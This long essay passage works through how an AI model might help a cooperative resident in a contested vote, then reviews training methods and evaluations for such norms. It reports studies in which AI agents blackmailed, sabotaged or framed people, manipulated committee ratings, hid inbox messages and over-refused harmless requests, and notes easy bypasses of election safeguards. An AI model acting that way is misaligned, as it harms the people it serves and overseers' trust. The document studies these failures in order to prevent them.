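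Small groups may be more vulnerable. In the same study, only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had such a winner, though some of the others may have been ties, which are more likely when few people vote. Kurrild-Klitgaard cites a survey by Adrian Van Deemen that found cycles in 9% to 10% of 265 collective decisions, but few of the studies it covered looked at committees or boards. Malthe Munkøe found probable cycles in four of 97 contests to choose Danish mayors. Mackie's argument also depends partly on professional politicians being too shrewd to fall for such tricks, so it may apply less to neighbours who meet twice a year and have had less practice.

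An assistant could make the trick easier. If someone knows how every voter ranks the options, a computer can quickly find an order that makes a given option win, if one exists. But the resident is unlikely to know 60 complete rankings, and a plan based on wrong guesses can backfire. In the first example, leaving the garden until last gave the resident the playground, their least favourite option, when the parking supporters thought ahead.

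### Explaining the move to the other members

Most requests about procedure are simpler than this. As with tailored messages, the assistant can ask whether the move would still work if the resident explained it to the other members before the vote. The people it disadvantages should also get a better reason for it than that they would have voted against the resident.

| Request | What the resident would have to say | What the assistant should do |
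|---|---|---|
| Explain the bylaws | "I looked up how we decide this" | Help, and quote the clause |
| Draft a motion or amendment | "I'd like us to consider this option" | Help, in plain wording |
| Challenge a faulty notice | "The rules require 14 days and we got nine" | Help, and suggest doing it now |
| Hold the vote when opponents are away | "I chose that week because you'd be in Spain" | Decline, and suggest a better date |
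| Break a quorum | Depends on the reason | Help only with an open boycott for a good reason |
| Bury a clause in a long document | "I hoped you wouldn't reach page 31" | Decline, and offer a summary of the changes |

A motion should leave no doubt about what a yes vote does. A motion worded "That members do not oppose retaining the present restriction on parking" will confuse people on both sides. Amendments need more thought, because a member can use one to wreck a proposal. Suppose the resident wants to add £40,000 of electric chargers to the parking plan, expecting the extra cost to sink it. If the resident admitted this, car owners would vote the amendment down. The assistant shouldn't help present the chargers as an improvement the resident wants. If the resident does believe that a car park without chargers would soon be out of date, the assistant can help them argue that openly.

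Challenging a faulty notice is usually harmless. But a resident who spots the mistake a week before the meeting and plans to mention it only if the garden loses is willing to accept the vote only if they win. The assistant should first check how the rulebook counts the days, since a resident who leaves out the day of posting may reach a different total from the secretary. If the notice is faulty, the assistant should help the resident write to the board at once, while the board can still correct the notice or move the meeting.

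The date can matter as much as the arguments. If parking is ahead 22–19, the garden's supporters can either persuade two households to switch or win 19–18 by holding the meeting while four parking families are on holiday. The resident may have a good reason for wanting a different date, such as waiting for the drainage quote. A useful test is whether the resident would accept the same date if the garden's supporters were away instead. If the hall is free only in August, the assistant can suggest postal votes or proxies so that families on holiday can still vote.

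Breaking a quorum means staying away, or walking out, so that too few members remain to make a decision. Suppose the quorum is 30 households, and 33 come to the meeting, 18 for parking and 15 for the garden. The garden side would lose a vote, but it can prevent one if four of its supporters leave. Unlike a buried clause, this tactic works even when everyone knows about it, so whether the assistant should help depends on the resident's reason. If the board called the meeting at three days' notice, the assistant can help the garden group announce that it will stay away until members have had proper warning. It should decline to invent excuses for the four to leave, or to plan walkouts from every meeting until the parking side gives up. It should also point out that some rulebooks let a second meeting go ahead with a smaller quorum.

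The buried clause is the easiest to judge. Suppose the resident is helping to revise the cooperative's 40-page rulebook and wants to put a sentence on page 31 requiring a three-quarters majority for any change to the garden. Members might well support that rule if they noticed it, so the assistant should offer to draft it as a separate motion.

When the options form a cycle, any voting order favours somebody. The assistant can suggest that members rank all three options and agree beforehand what to do if the rankings produce a cycle. The Borda count, which gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, settles many disagreements. In the first example, though, every option gets 60 points. The members could then draw lots for the voting order, or look for a plan that combines a smaller garden with some play equipment.

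### Keeping tactics secret

People in most contests hide their tactics. Campaigns, for example, don't publish their lists of undecided voters. If an assistant helped only with tactics the resident was willing to reveal, the resident would be at a disadvantage against neighbours who plan in private, perhaps with a less scrupulous assistant. The parking side can also read the rulebook, and the resident isn't obliged to help them spot an opportunity in it.

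The resident doesn't have to reveal everything to pass the test. If they did, this would be a strong objection. A move passes if it would survive an explanation, and many private plans would. If the undecided list leaked, the people on it might be mildly embarrassed, but they would still have their votes and know what they were voting on. The parking supporters who vote for the playground to keep the garden out also pass, because they use only their own votes and the assistant can explain that tactic to anyone. Mackie even thinks strategic voting does good, because it keeps results close to the centre of opinion.

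The hidden clause and the August date are different because they work by keeping members from understanding the decision or taking part in it. Chess players accept traps when they sit down to play, and the result affects only them. The cooperative votes to find out what its members want, and all 60 households have to live with the result.

Some moves have to stay secret for a while. A resident collecting signatures for a special meeting may not want the chair to know until they have enough, in case the board changes the rules first. The other members would probably accept that explanation afterwards, even if the chair didn't.

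### Members who face an entrenched board

A board that prepares every agenda has an advantage even if it follows the rules. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a body that alone decides which budget goes to a local referendum. Suppose the cooperative's board wants to spend as much as possible on the grounds. The median household would ideally spend £30,000, and minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. If a no vote means spending nothing, that household will accept anything below £60,000, because zero is £30,000 too little. If a no vote still leaves £20,000, it will accept anything below £40,000. The board therefore gains by making rejection look disastrous. It loses that advantage if a member can move an amendment to spend £30,000.

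Many members don't know whether they can propose an amendment. The assistant can find the clause on amendments, work out the deadline and put the motion in the required form. If the rulebook lets a tenth of households call a special meeting, the assistant can tell the resident that six signatures are needed and draft the request. It can also read the board's 40-page revision and point out what page 31 would change. Refusing to help with procedure would mostly benefit people who already know the rules.

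The assistant should work from the cooperative's current rulebook rather than general knowledge of how associations work, since one cooperative may allow amendments at the meeting and another may require them a week ahead. It should quote the wording it relies on and say when the text is ambiguous. National or state law may override the rulebook. For a decision that would be expensive to undo, such as digging up the garden, the resident may need a lawyer.

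The assistant also should not encourage the resident to see a plot in every decision. Ryan, another critic of Riker, argues that habitually looking for hidden strategy behind political arguments threatens the deliberation that democratic policy-making needs. The board may have chosen August because the contractor's quote expires in September. The assistant can suggest asking why the board chose that date before drafting an accusation.

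A resident with an assistant could also overwhelm a volunteer board by submitting 20 valid motions a month or demanding every invoice since 1998. Each request might be within the rules, but the other members would object if they knew the aim was to keep the board too busy to hold the vote. The assistant should help the resident choose and request the two or three documents that bear on the car park.

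## Writing the norm down and training a model to follow it

A developer that wanted a rule for votes in small groups could start from something like this draft, which is only an illustration:

> When someone asks for help to win a vote or discussion in a group they belong to, help them make the strongest honest case for their side. The decision binds the other members too, so don't help deceive them, exploit their weaknesses, compile private details about them, disguise one author as many, or keep members from understanding the decision or taking part. If you are unsure about a tactic, check whether it would still work if the user explained it to the people it affects. If only part of a request breaks these rules, do the rest as well as you can and say briefly what you left out. Don't refuse because a request mentions votes, opponents or tactics. Give every side the same effort, and don't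 lecture.

### Six contrasting requests

A model also needs examples, because people can read "exploit their weaknesses" in many ways.

| The resident's request | Desired answer |
|---|---|
| "Write to all 60 households and get them to keep the garden" | Write a one-sided letter from facts the resident can source, with no warnings |
| "List each neighbour's weak spots and write letters that use them" | Decline the list in a sentence, then draft an open letter that answers the neighbours' objections |
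| "Write something my five supporters can send to the board" | Write a shared text that names the garden group |
| "Write it five ways so the board can't tell it came from me" | Decline to disguise the source, and offer the shared text or help with each supporter's own reasons |
| "Get the vote moved past the 20th, when the drainage quote arrives" | Draft the request to the board and give the reason |
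| "Get the vote moved past the 20th, when the car owners go away" | Decline, and suggest a date when most households can come |

The requests form three pairs. The two requests in each pair have the same subject and share many words, so a model that reacts to words like "vote" or "supporters" will get one of them wrong.

When the resident asks for people's weak spots, the assistant should help with only part of the request. It might write, "I won't list people's weak spots, but here's a letter to everyone that deals with the objections you mentioned." The letter should be as good as if the resident had asked for nothing else. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it isn't helping, though it doesn't have to give its reasons.

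OpenAI recommends short examples near a difficult boundary, usually with a good answer and a bad one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the bad answer starts by asking for an ethical justification. Similarly, a bad answer to the first garden request would start with a paragraph about respecting car owners. The examples should include some bad answers that are too cautious and some that help too much.

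### Judging answers against written principles

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and then learns from example answers, which is called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely.

Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce both the examples and the scores. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They prompted it to criticise each answer according to one of 16 principles, picked at random, and then to rewrite the answer. After four rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. That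 model then wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices instead of human ratings of harm, and combined them with human ratings of helpfulness to train a preference model, which supplied the scores for reinforcement learning.

For the garden norm, the prompts would be requests from many kinds of group. If the model's first answer to the second request listed Ruth's dread of arguments and Maureen's grief, the critique would be that the list exploits weaknesses, and the rewritten answer would have an open letter instead. The 16 principles all concerned harm, but this norm also forbids needless refusals, so the data should include harmless requests that the model first refused, with critiques that identify the help it withheld.

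Anthropic still trains on written principles, using its current constitution to create training data and rank responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Its researchers have found that examples of good behaviour are much more effective when they include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

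A much smaller set of conversations worked better still. In these, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on three million tokens (short pieces of text) of such advice reduced the rate to about 1%. Reaching that rate with transcripts resembling the tests took about 85 million tokens. Most of the benefit depended on giving Claude the relevant part of the constitution and having it rewrite each answer. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

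The user in those conversations is in much the same position as the resident. Training data for the garden norm could include a shop steward who wants to hide a pay offer until after the strike ballot, or a club treasurer who wants to bury a fee rise in the accounts. The assistant would explain what the members would lose and help find an honest way to win. The examples should vary because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of their tests improved the test results without improving the model's behavior more generally. A model trained on ten thousand garden disputes might likewise learn little about union branches. Their experiments also measured what an AI did when acting for itself, so they don't show that the same data would improve its answers to a resident.

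### Reasoning over the text of a rule

A model trained only on approved and rejected answers has to work out the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this takes a lot of data and leaves the model with a poor sense of the rule's boundaries. OpenAI instead taught the model the text of its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering.

The developer starts with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and trains it to be helpful without any safety data. The developer then adds the relevant rules to each request and records the model's reasoning and answer. Another model, also given the rules, filters out bad results. The developer removes the rules from the remaining prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, reinforcement learning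 rewards answers that a grader with access to the rules scores highly. This method made OpenAI's o1 model better at resisting attempts to trick it and at answering harmless requests that looked dangerous.

For the request to disguise a letter, the recorded reasoning might include the points that the resident is free to recruit supporters, that five different wordings would make one author look like five, and that a signed group letter would still reach the board. The answer would offer that letter. The data should also include requests that the reasoning gives no grounds to object to, such as the request to wait for the drainage quote. Otherwise the model might learn to object whenever it thinks about the rule.

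*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a later approach, in which a stronger teacher model writes reasoning for a weaker model to learn from, and finds that larger teachers produce fewer harmful answers.

In 2024, OpenAI contrasted its method, deliberative alignment, with constitutional AI, in which the model being trained never saw the principles. That contrast is weaker now because Anthropic also trains Claude on documents about its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues found that such documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. A model can still know a rule and fail to follow it. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that deliberative alignment helps but isn't a complete solution, since a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and no training can cover every situation.

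### Rewarding the most useful safe answer

OpenAI trained its o3 model either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The model gave full electrical details for igniting a firework compound when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the question was reworded more bluntly to request the same information. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) blamed training that focused on the user's apparent intent. They trained GPT-5 to focus on whether its own answer would be safe.

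Their method builds on deliberative alignment but uses three kinds of example answers: a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores how safe the answer is and another scores how helpful it is, each from zero to one, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A useful alternative counts as helpful even if it isn't what the user asked for.

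Here is how the reward might work for the request about weak spots, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the weaknesses and how to use them | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| General advice on pressuring people who hate conflict | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Declines the list and drafts an open letter | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
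| The same, plus a line about Maureen's late husband | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The open letter's overall score is eight times that of the flat refusal, as the norm requires. But the letter that plays on Maureen's grief scores slightly higher still, because the grader took off too little for mild manipulation. For the open letter to come out ahead, the grader would have to give the manipulative one a safety score below about 0.84. Only the safety score reflects the neighbours' interests, so a developer would have to write the grading instructions with those interests in mind. The training data would consist of requests, those instructions and sample answers that show how much a small violation should lower the score.

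The method did well in the areas that Yuan and colleagues tested, which included crime, hate speech and private information. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by nine percentage points when the user's intent was unclear. The two models differ in many other ways, so better evidence comes from a controlled comparison of two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated their answers about equally safe (90% with the new method and 87% with refusal training), but found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version 30%. These results don't show how the method would handle requests about a residents' ballot.

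A limited answer can still be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. A grading model judged answers to ambiguous requests unsafe 58% of the time when models gave general information on the same topic, and 19% of the time when they turned the request into a safer task and did that task in detail. Models may have chosen general answers for the riskiest requests, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, general advice on pressuring people who hate conflict would be enough to help Ruth's next-door neighbor pressure her. The example answers should therefore replace the list of weaknesses with a letter, not a vaguer list.

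### How the training could go wrong

A model can learn to over-refuse from the people who rate its answers. Bai and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. A model can also learn to over-refuse from unbalanced data. If "vote" and "undecided neighbours" appear mostly in requests the model should decline, it may learn to decline any request that contains them.

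Even a small rate of mistaken refusals matters when most requests are reasonable. If 960 of 1,000 requests about community votes are harmless, a model that refuses 5% of those turns away 48 people, more than the 40 who asked for something bad. The training data should include harmless requests in alarming language, such as "How do I kill this motion?" or "Which of their arguments should I attack first?" Avoiding such refusals is also a matter of principle. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to intellectual freedom, under which people may debate any idea as long as the model doesn't cause significant harm.

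*Accepting a reworded request.* A resident who is refused a list of everyone's weaknesses might ask for their "communication preferences" instead. Uppaal and colleagues gave models five wordings of each ambiguous request. In 25% of cases, a model answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. Better knowledge of the rule might not fix this. The researchers also took requests that models had answered unsafely and asked those models separately how they should respond. Some, notably GPT-5.4, often recognised that they should give a limited answer or refuse. These models would probably benefit more from practice at giving the right answer than from more explanation of the rule.

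*A model may accept the request in pieces.* The resident could ask who dislikes arguments, then ask how to write a friendly reminder, then ask for a reminder to Ruth, and then ask for eight more. Each message looks harmless by itself, so the training data needs whole conversations in which the right answer to the last message depends on the earlier ones. Uppaal and colleagues tested only single messages, so their results give no evidence about this problem. Training can't fully solve it, because the resident can start a new conversation for each step.

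The training data should also include conversations in which the resident drops a bad idea and asks for something honest, because Anthropic's earlier assistant sometimes kept giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. If a resident accepts that a list of weak spots was a bad idea and then asks for a letter, the assistant should write a good one.

Training a model to follow a written norm can make it lecture users. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained for too long on their principles could become harsh, or add stock phrases telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help. Teaching the model the reasons for a norm might bring the problem back, since the transcripts that worked best for Kutasov and colleagues explained the assistant's values in the answer itself.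 For small requests, a developer could put the explanation in training documents or in the model's private reasoning, and keep the example answers short. If a resident asks for five disguised letters, for example, the assistant needs only one sentence to explain why it won't write them.

A model may help garden supporters more warmly than car park supporters because its training text favours gardens. If the model that grades its answers has the same bias, reinforcement learning could strengthen it. Each training request should therefore have a matching one in which a car owner asks for the same help, and the grader should compare how much effort went into the two answers. If the grader compared the strength of the letters instead, the model might learn to invent facts when the real ones are weak.

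### Fixed rules or trained judgement

Suppose someone tells the assistant that they are the cooperative's secretary and pastes in the service-charge records. They explain that the rulebook bars households in arrears from voting, and ask for a list of those households. A real secretary would have good reason to ask, but a campaigner could use the same list to frighten Colin, and the assistant can't tell which one is writing.

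A fixed rule might forbid the model from sorting members by debt for anyone who mentions a contested vote. Askell and Carlsmith say such rules let people know what to expect, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to talk the model into behaving badly. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when the model's judgement may not be good enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it. The last condition applies here because anyone can claim to be the secretary.

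OpenAI adds that a more intelligent model would still need written rules. Intelligence doesn't settle which values should win when they conflict, and people need a public text to tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended. The model also rarely knows the user's full situation, and specific rules make its answers to similar requests more consistent. Consistency is especially valuable in a vote, where the two sides may ask for the same tactic in different words.

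The case for judgement is that rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. A model following the rule about debts would turn away every honest secretary. Askell and Carlsmith also worry that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader about itself. If they trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the user, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it was talking to. Training it to remind every resident to respect the neighbours might have a similar effect.

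They suggest imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message, and choosing the best single response to all of them. If 900 of them are real secretaries, helping does more good than harm unless each misuse is over nine times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. But if people learn that the claim works, and half of those making it are campaigners, the assistant should refuse whenever a misuse is worse than an unnecessary refusal. These numbers are guesses, and the model's would be too. Askell and Carlsmith accept that some users will lie, and argue that a person who gives false information to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the harm. That is a fair way to judge the assistant, but it does little to help Colin.

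How much a refusal would inconvenience honest users is a good guide to which approach to use. Suppose the resident says that five neighbours have agreed to let him or her sign for them. A fixed rule against writing in someone else's name would delay an honest resident by a few minutes, because the neighbours can send the message themselves, so the rule is worth having even if nearly everyone who makes the claim is truthful. Refusing the secretary would do more harm, since the cooperative can't hold a valid vote without knowing who may take part, so the assistant should consider the rest of the conversation. It should help if the user has been preparing ballot papers, and decline if the user asked an hour earlier how to put pressure on Colin.

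Both companies combine the two approaches. Anthropic has a few absolute prohibitions, and OpenAI accepts that explicit rules can't capture everything that matters. The draft rule needs both approaches too. Its test doesn't distinguish a justified quorum walkout from an unjustified one, because both are done openly. The developer could add a clause about quorums, but the next cooperative would find a tactic it didn't cover. A model that had also learned the reason for the test, which is that members should get a fair chance to decide, could consider how much notice the board gave.

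## Checking what models do

After training a model on a norm, a developer has to test whether the model follows it. Developers and outside researchers have built many relevant tests, though mostly with public elections, national politics or serious crimes in mind.

### Auditing models against their own rules

An auditor can check a developer's model against the developer's own behaviour specification, rule by rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this with documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It divided the documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write requests to test each one, keeping 20 per statement. Sixteen models, all now old, answered the 2,360 requests, and language models judged whether each answer complied.

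When each company's models judged their own answers, Anthropic's followed Anthropic's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's followed OpenAI's 76% of the time, and Google's followed Google's 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on the rule against political manipulation, the one closest to the garden vote. The researchers chose requests that would draw a mixture of good and bad answers, so these figures don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use. The figures also aren't a fair ranking of the companies, because each company has different rules and Google's researchers had written theirs for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow.

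Twenty requests per rule is enough to find a serious problem but not to measure it. If a model passes 16 of 20, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The judges also made mistakes. They failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule on emergencies called for a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule.

This kind of audit also can't find problems that the rules don't cover. Suppose a model writes a letter that plays on John's insecurities about parking. A judge applying OpenAI's rule on "political views" might pass the letter because a car park isn't political.

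Developers run similar checks themselves. In February 2025, OpenAI released the prompts it was using to test its models against the Model Spec, and reported significant improvement since the previous May. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues looked for weak spots in the specifications by giving 12 models more than 300,000 scenarios in which two reasonable principles conflict. Strong disagreement between models often indicated a problem in the rules. Loyalty to the resident and fairness to the neighbours would be a good pair of principles to test this way.

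### Tests built around elections

Anthropic also tests how its models handle election requests. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but one of the 600. The even split is sensible because a model that refused everything would score only 50%. But a model that responds appropriately to all 300 harmful requests could still fail on up to about 1% of such requests.

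The models did worse in longer conversations. Anthropic simulated people who try, step by step, to get help with an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion through means such as fake personas or invented content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. If a 6% failure rate applied independently to each new conversation, a resident who tried ten times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Failures probably cluster around particular tactics, so the real chance would depend on whether the resident found one that worked.

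Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person directing each step. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, only two new models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks. A campaign in one building would probably be easier to automate than a national one, since it needs 60 known addresses and no network of fake accounts.

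Outside tests were less reassuring. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) reports that in tests of six popular models, people could easily bypass the election safeguards. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because Anthropic based its 600 requests on how people actually talk to Claude about elections, and someone trying to get round a safeguard may word things differently.

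Much of the developers' other election work doesn't apply to small groups. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now gives American users registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials. Nobody compiles the quorum rules of housing cooperatives, so an assistant has no comparable source to check when a resident gets the quorum wrong.

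### The same request from both sides

Developers use paired prompts to check whether a model helps one side more than the other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 political topics. Both prompts in a pair contain the same kind of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or a funny story, but from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model engaged equally well with both prompts, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

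Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% in April 2026. The test focused on American politics and was limited to one reply at a time, so a model that gave both sides equally good first drafts but helped only one side revise would have passed.

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers. This is usually good in an analysis, but in a letter that a resident will sign, an unrequested caveat weakens the case. A test of campaign letters for a community vote should therefore check that the model adds equally few caveats to letters for each side, rather than reward it for adding them.

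Automated graders agree with each other more often than people do, but they can still be wrong. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If a parking supporter asked for a letter and got a thoughtful paragraph about shared spaces, they would have had worse help than the garden's supporters, but the grader might still have passed the pair.

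OpenAI published its own test in October 2025, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, OpenAI worded a question from five political positions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The graders looked for answers in which ChatGPT expressed its own political opinions, inflamed or dismissed the user's, covered only one side, or refused without good reason. The test suits someone who wants to know what to think about an issue, but the resident has already decided and wants a one-sided letter, which such a test might count as bias.

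### Whether models try to manipulate people

Some tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people of things it shouldn't. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced one, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They gave models 600 statements to argue for, ranging from harmless opinions to incitements to murder. Each model talked for three rounds with another model playing a sceptical user, and an evaluator model judged whether each message attempted to persuade. The evaluator's judgements matched those of human labellers 84% of the time.

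On the 100 most harmful statements, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user 59 times. When the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts, it refused every time. A model might likewise refuse to list Ruth's weaknesses but then write a persuasive message that uses them.

Newer models differ widely on this test. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that by February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

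Counting how often a model tries to persuade makes sense for causes nobody should argue for, but an assistant should argue for the garden when the resident asks. All the models in the first study argued for harmless opinions every time, so most would presumably write the letter. The test doesn't record how a model persuades, such as whether it uses a real paving quote or makes a widow feel guilty.

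Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied the methods themselves. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, the Google DeepMind team gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim, such as winning support for a policy. They told it to use manipulative tactics with some participants, and with others they gave it the same aim but told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. Another model then searched the public-policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

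Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the aim. On public policy, both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but the manipulative version had no detectable advantage over the other. In the studies of investing and health, it had an advantage on some measures. The researchers conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how well they work. A weak effect on readers is therefore not evidence that a letter was honest, so developers should also count the tactics.

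The eight tactics would cover an appeal to Maureen's grief, but not a plan to hold the vote in August, and probably not five honest-sounding letters that hide their common author. Gemini was also influencing the person it was talking to in these studies, whereas the resident's assistant writes for people who never see the conversation.

The closest thing to a small-group decision is a committee of AI agents. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six settings, one of which was a committee. Five agents rated four candidates, discussed them in two rounds and rated them again. One agent had a secret connection to a candidate. The researchers varied whether its instructions required honesty or permitted manipulation, what it stood to gain, and how strong its candidate was. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was permitted to manipulate, it rated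 its candidate 19.7 points above comparable rivals on a 20-point scale.

But that figure comes from the agent's private rating before the discussion began, so it measures bias rather than influence over the others. Zaman and colleagues also tried to score what agents said in the discussion. Their scoring program agreed with human checks only 76.9% of the time, below the 85% they had required in advance, so they dropped it. A test of community votes would face the same difficulty in scoring discussion.

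The main result is that the models' rankings for manipulation in one setting were almost unrelated to their rankings in another, with an average correlation of 0.055, so no single test should be relied on alone. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products. Six models are too few to measure any single correlation well, but the results give no reason to assume that a model that scores well on an election test will behave well in a cooperative.

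In another of their settings, which resembles handling a board's email, an agent had to sort 20 messages. Its instructions hinted that messages on a certain subject, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never hid these messages, but Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, often did, even when told never to let the subject affect how it handled a message. If a board in favour of parking gave an agent a similar hint, members' objections might never reach the other directors.

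### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. It then removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe dangers it monitors. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company planned to deal with persuasion through its terms of service instead, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and monitoring use after release.

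An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI found this reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, objected that persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states.

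The anonymous researcher is right about the difficulty, because a test of how much a model can change strangers' opinions would not have shown whether it would help a resident disguise five letters. But the replacement also leaves a gap in small groups. If a residents' ballot doesn't count as campaigning or lobbying, the terms of service may not restrict the request, and monitoring designed to enforce those terms would not need to detect it.

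### A test for community votes

A better test would start from ordinary requests and change one thing at a time. Here are four versions of a request for messages to the board.

| | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Asks for a letter from the garden group | Asks for the letter, then a shorter version, a Polish translation and a reminder |
| Concealed | Asks for five letters that look unconnected | Asks for the letter, then five versions in different voices, then to remove the group's name and send each on a different day |

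The test would run all four for a garden supporter and a parking supporter, once in a private cooperative and once in a parish that owns the land, for a total of 16 conversations. With 50 scenarios, such as a strike ballot, a club's fee rise and an online community's new rule, there would be 800 conversations.

In the open versions, the assistant should help throughout. In the concealed version with several messages, it should write the first letter, then refuse once it is clear the user wants to hide who organised the campaign. A model that refuses the first letter also fails. If the model answers differently when only the landowner changes, it may be treating every parish matter as a forbidden election campaign, or assuming that neighbours in a private building need no protection from deception.

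Half the scenarios should reverse which option is already in place, so that residents debate whether to dig up a car park to plant a garden. Otherwise the test can't distinguish a model that favors gardens from one that favors the status quo.

Each side should also get the same number of facts with sources. Graders can then count how many of those facts a letter uses, how many claims have no source, and how many unrequested caveats the model adds. If they judged only how convincing the letters were, their own opinions about cars would affect the scores. People, including some who have sat on a residents' board, should check a sample of the automated grades.

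A single average would hide most of what the test is meant to measure. This table gives invented percentages for how often three models gave the right answer.

| Model | Open, garden side | Open, parking side | Concealed, garden side | Concealed, parking side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

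Model B favours the garden in two ways. It fails one in five parking supporters who ask for honest help, and it helps one in five garden supporters with concealment. Each percentage would come from 200 conversations, so chance alone could produce a gap of about six points between the sides, but not 20.

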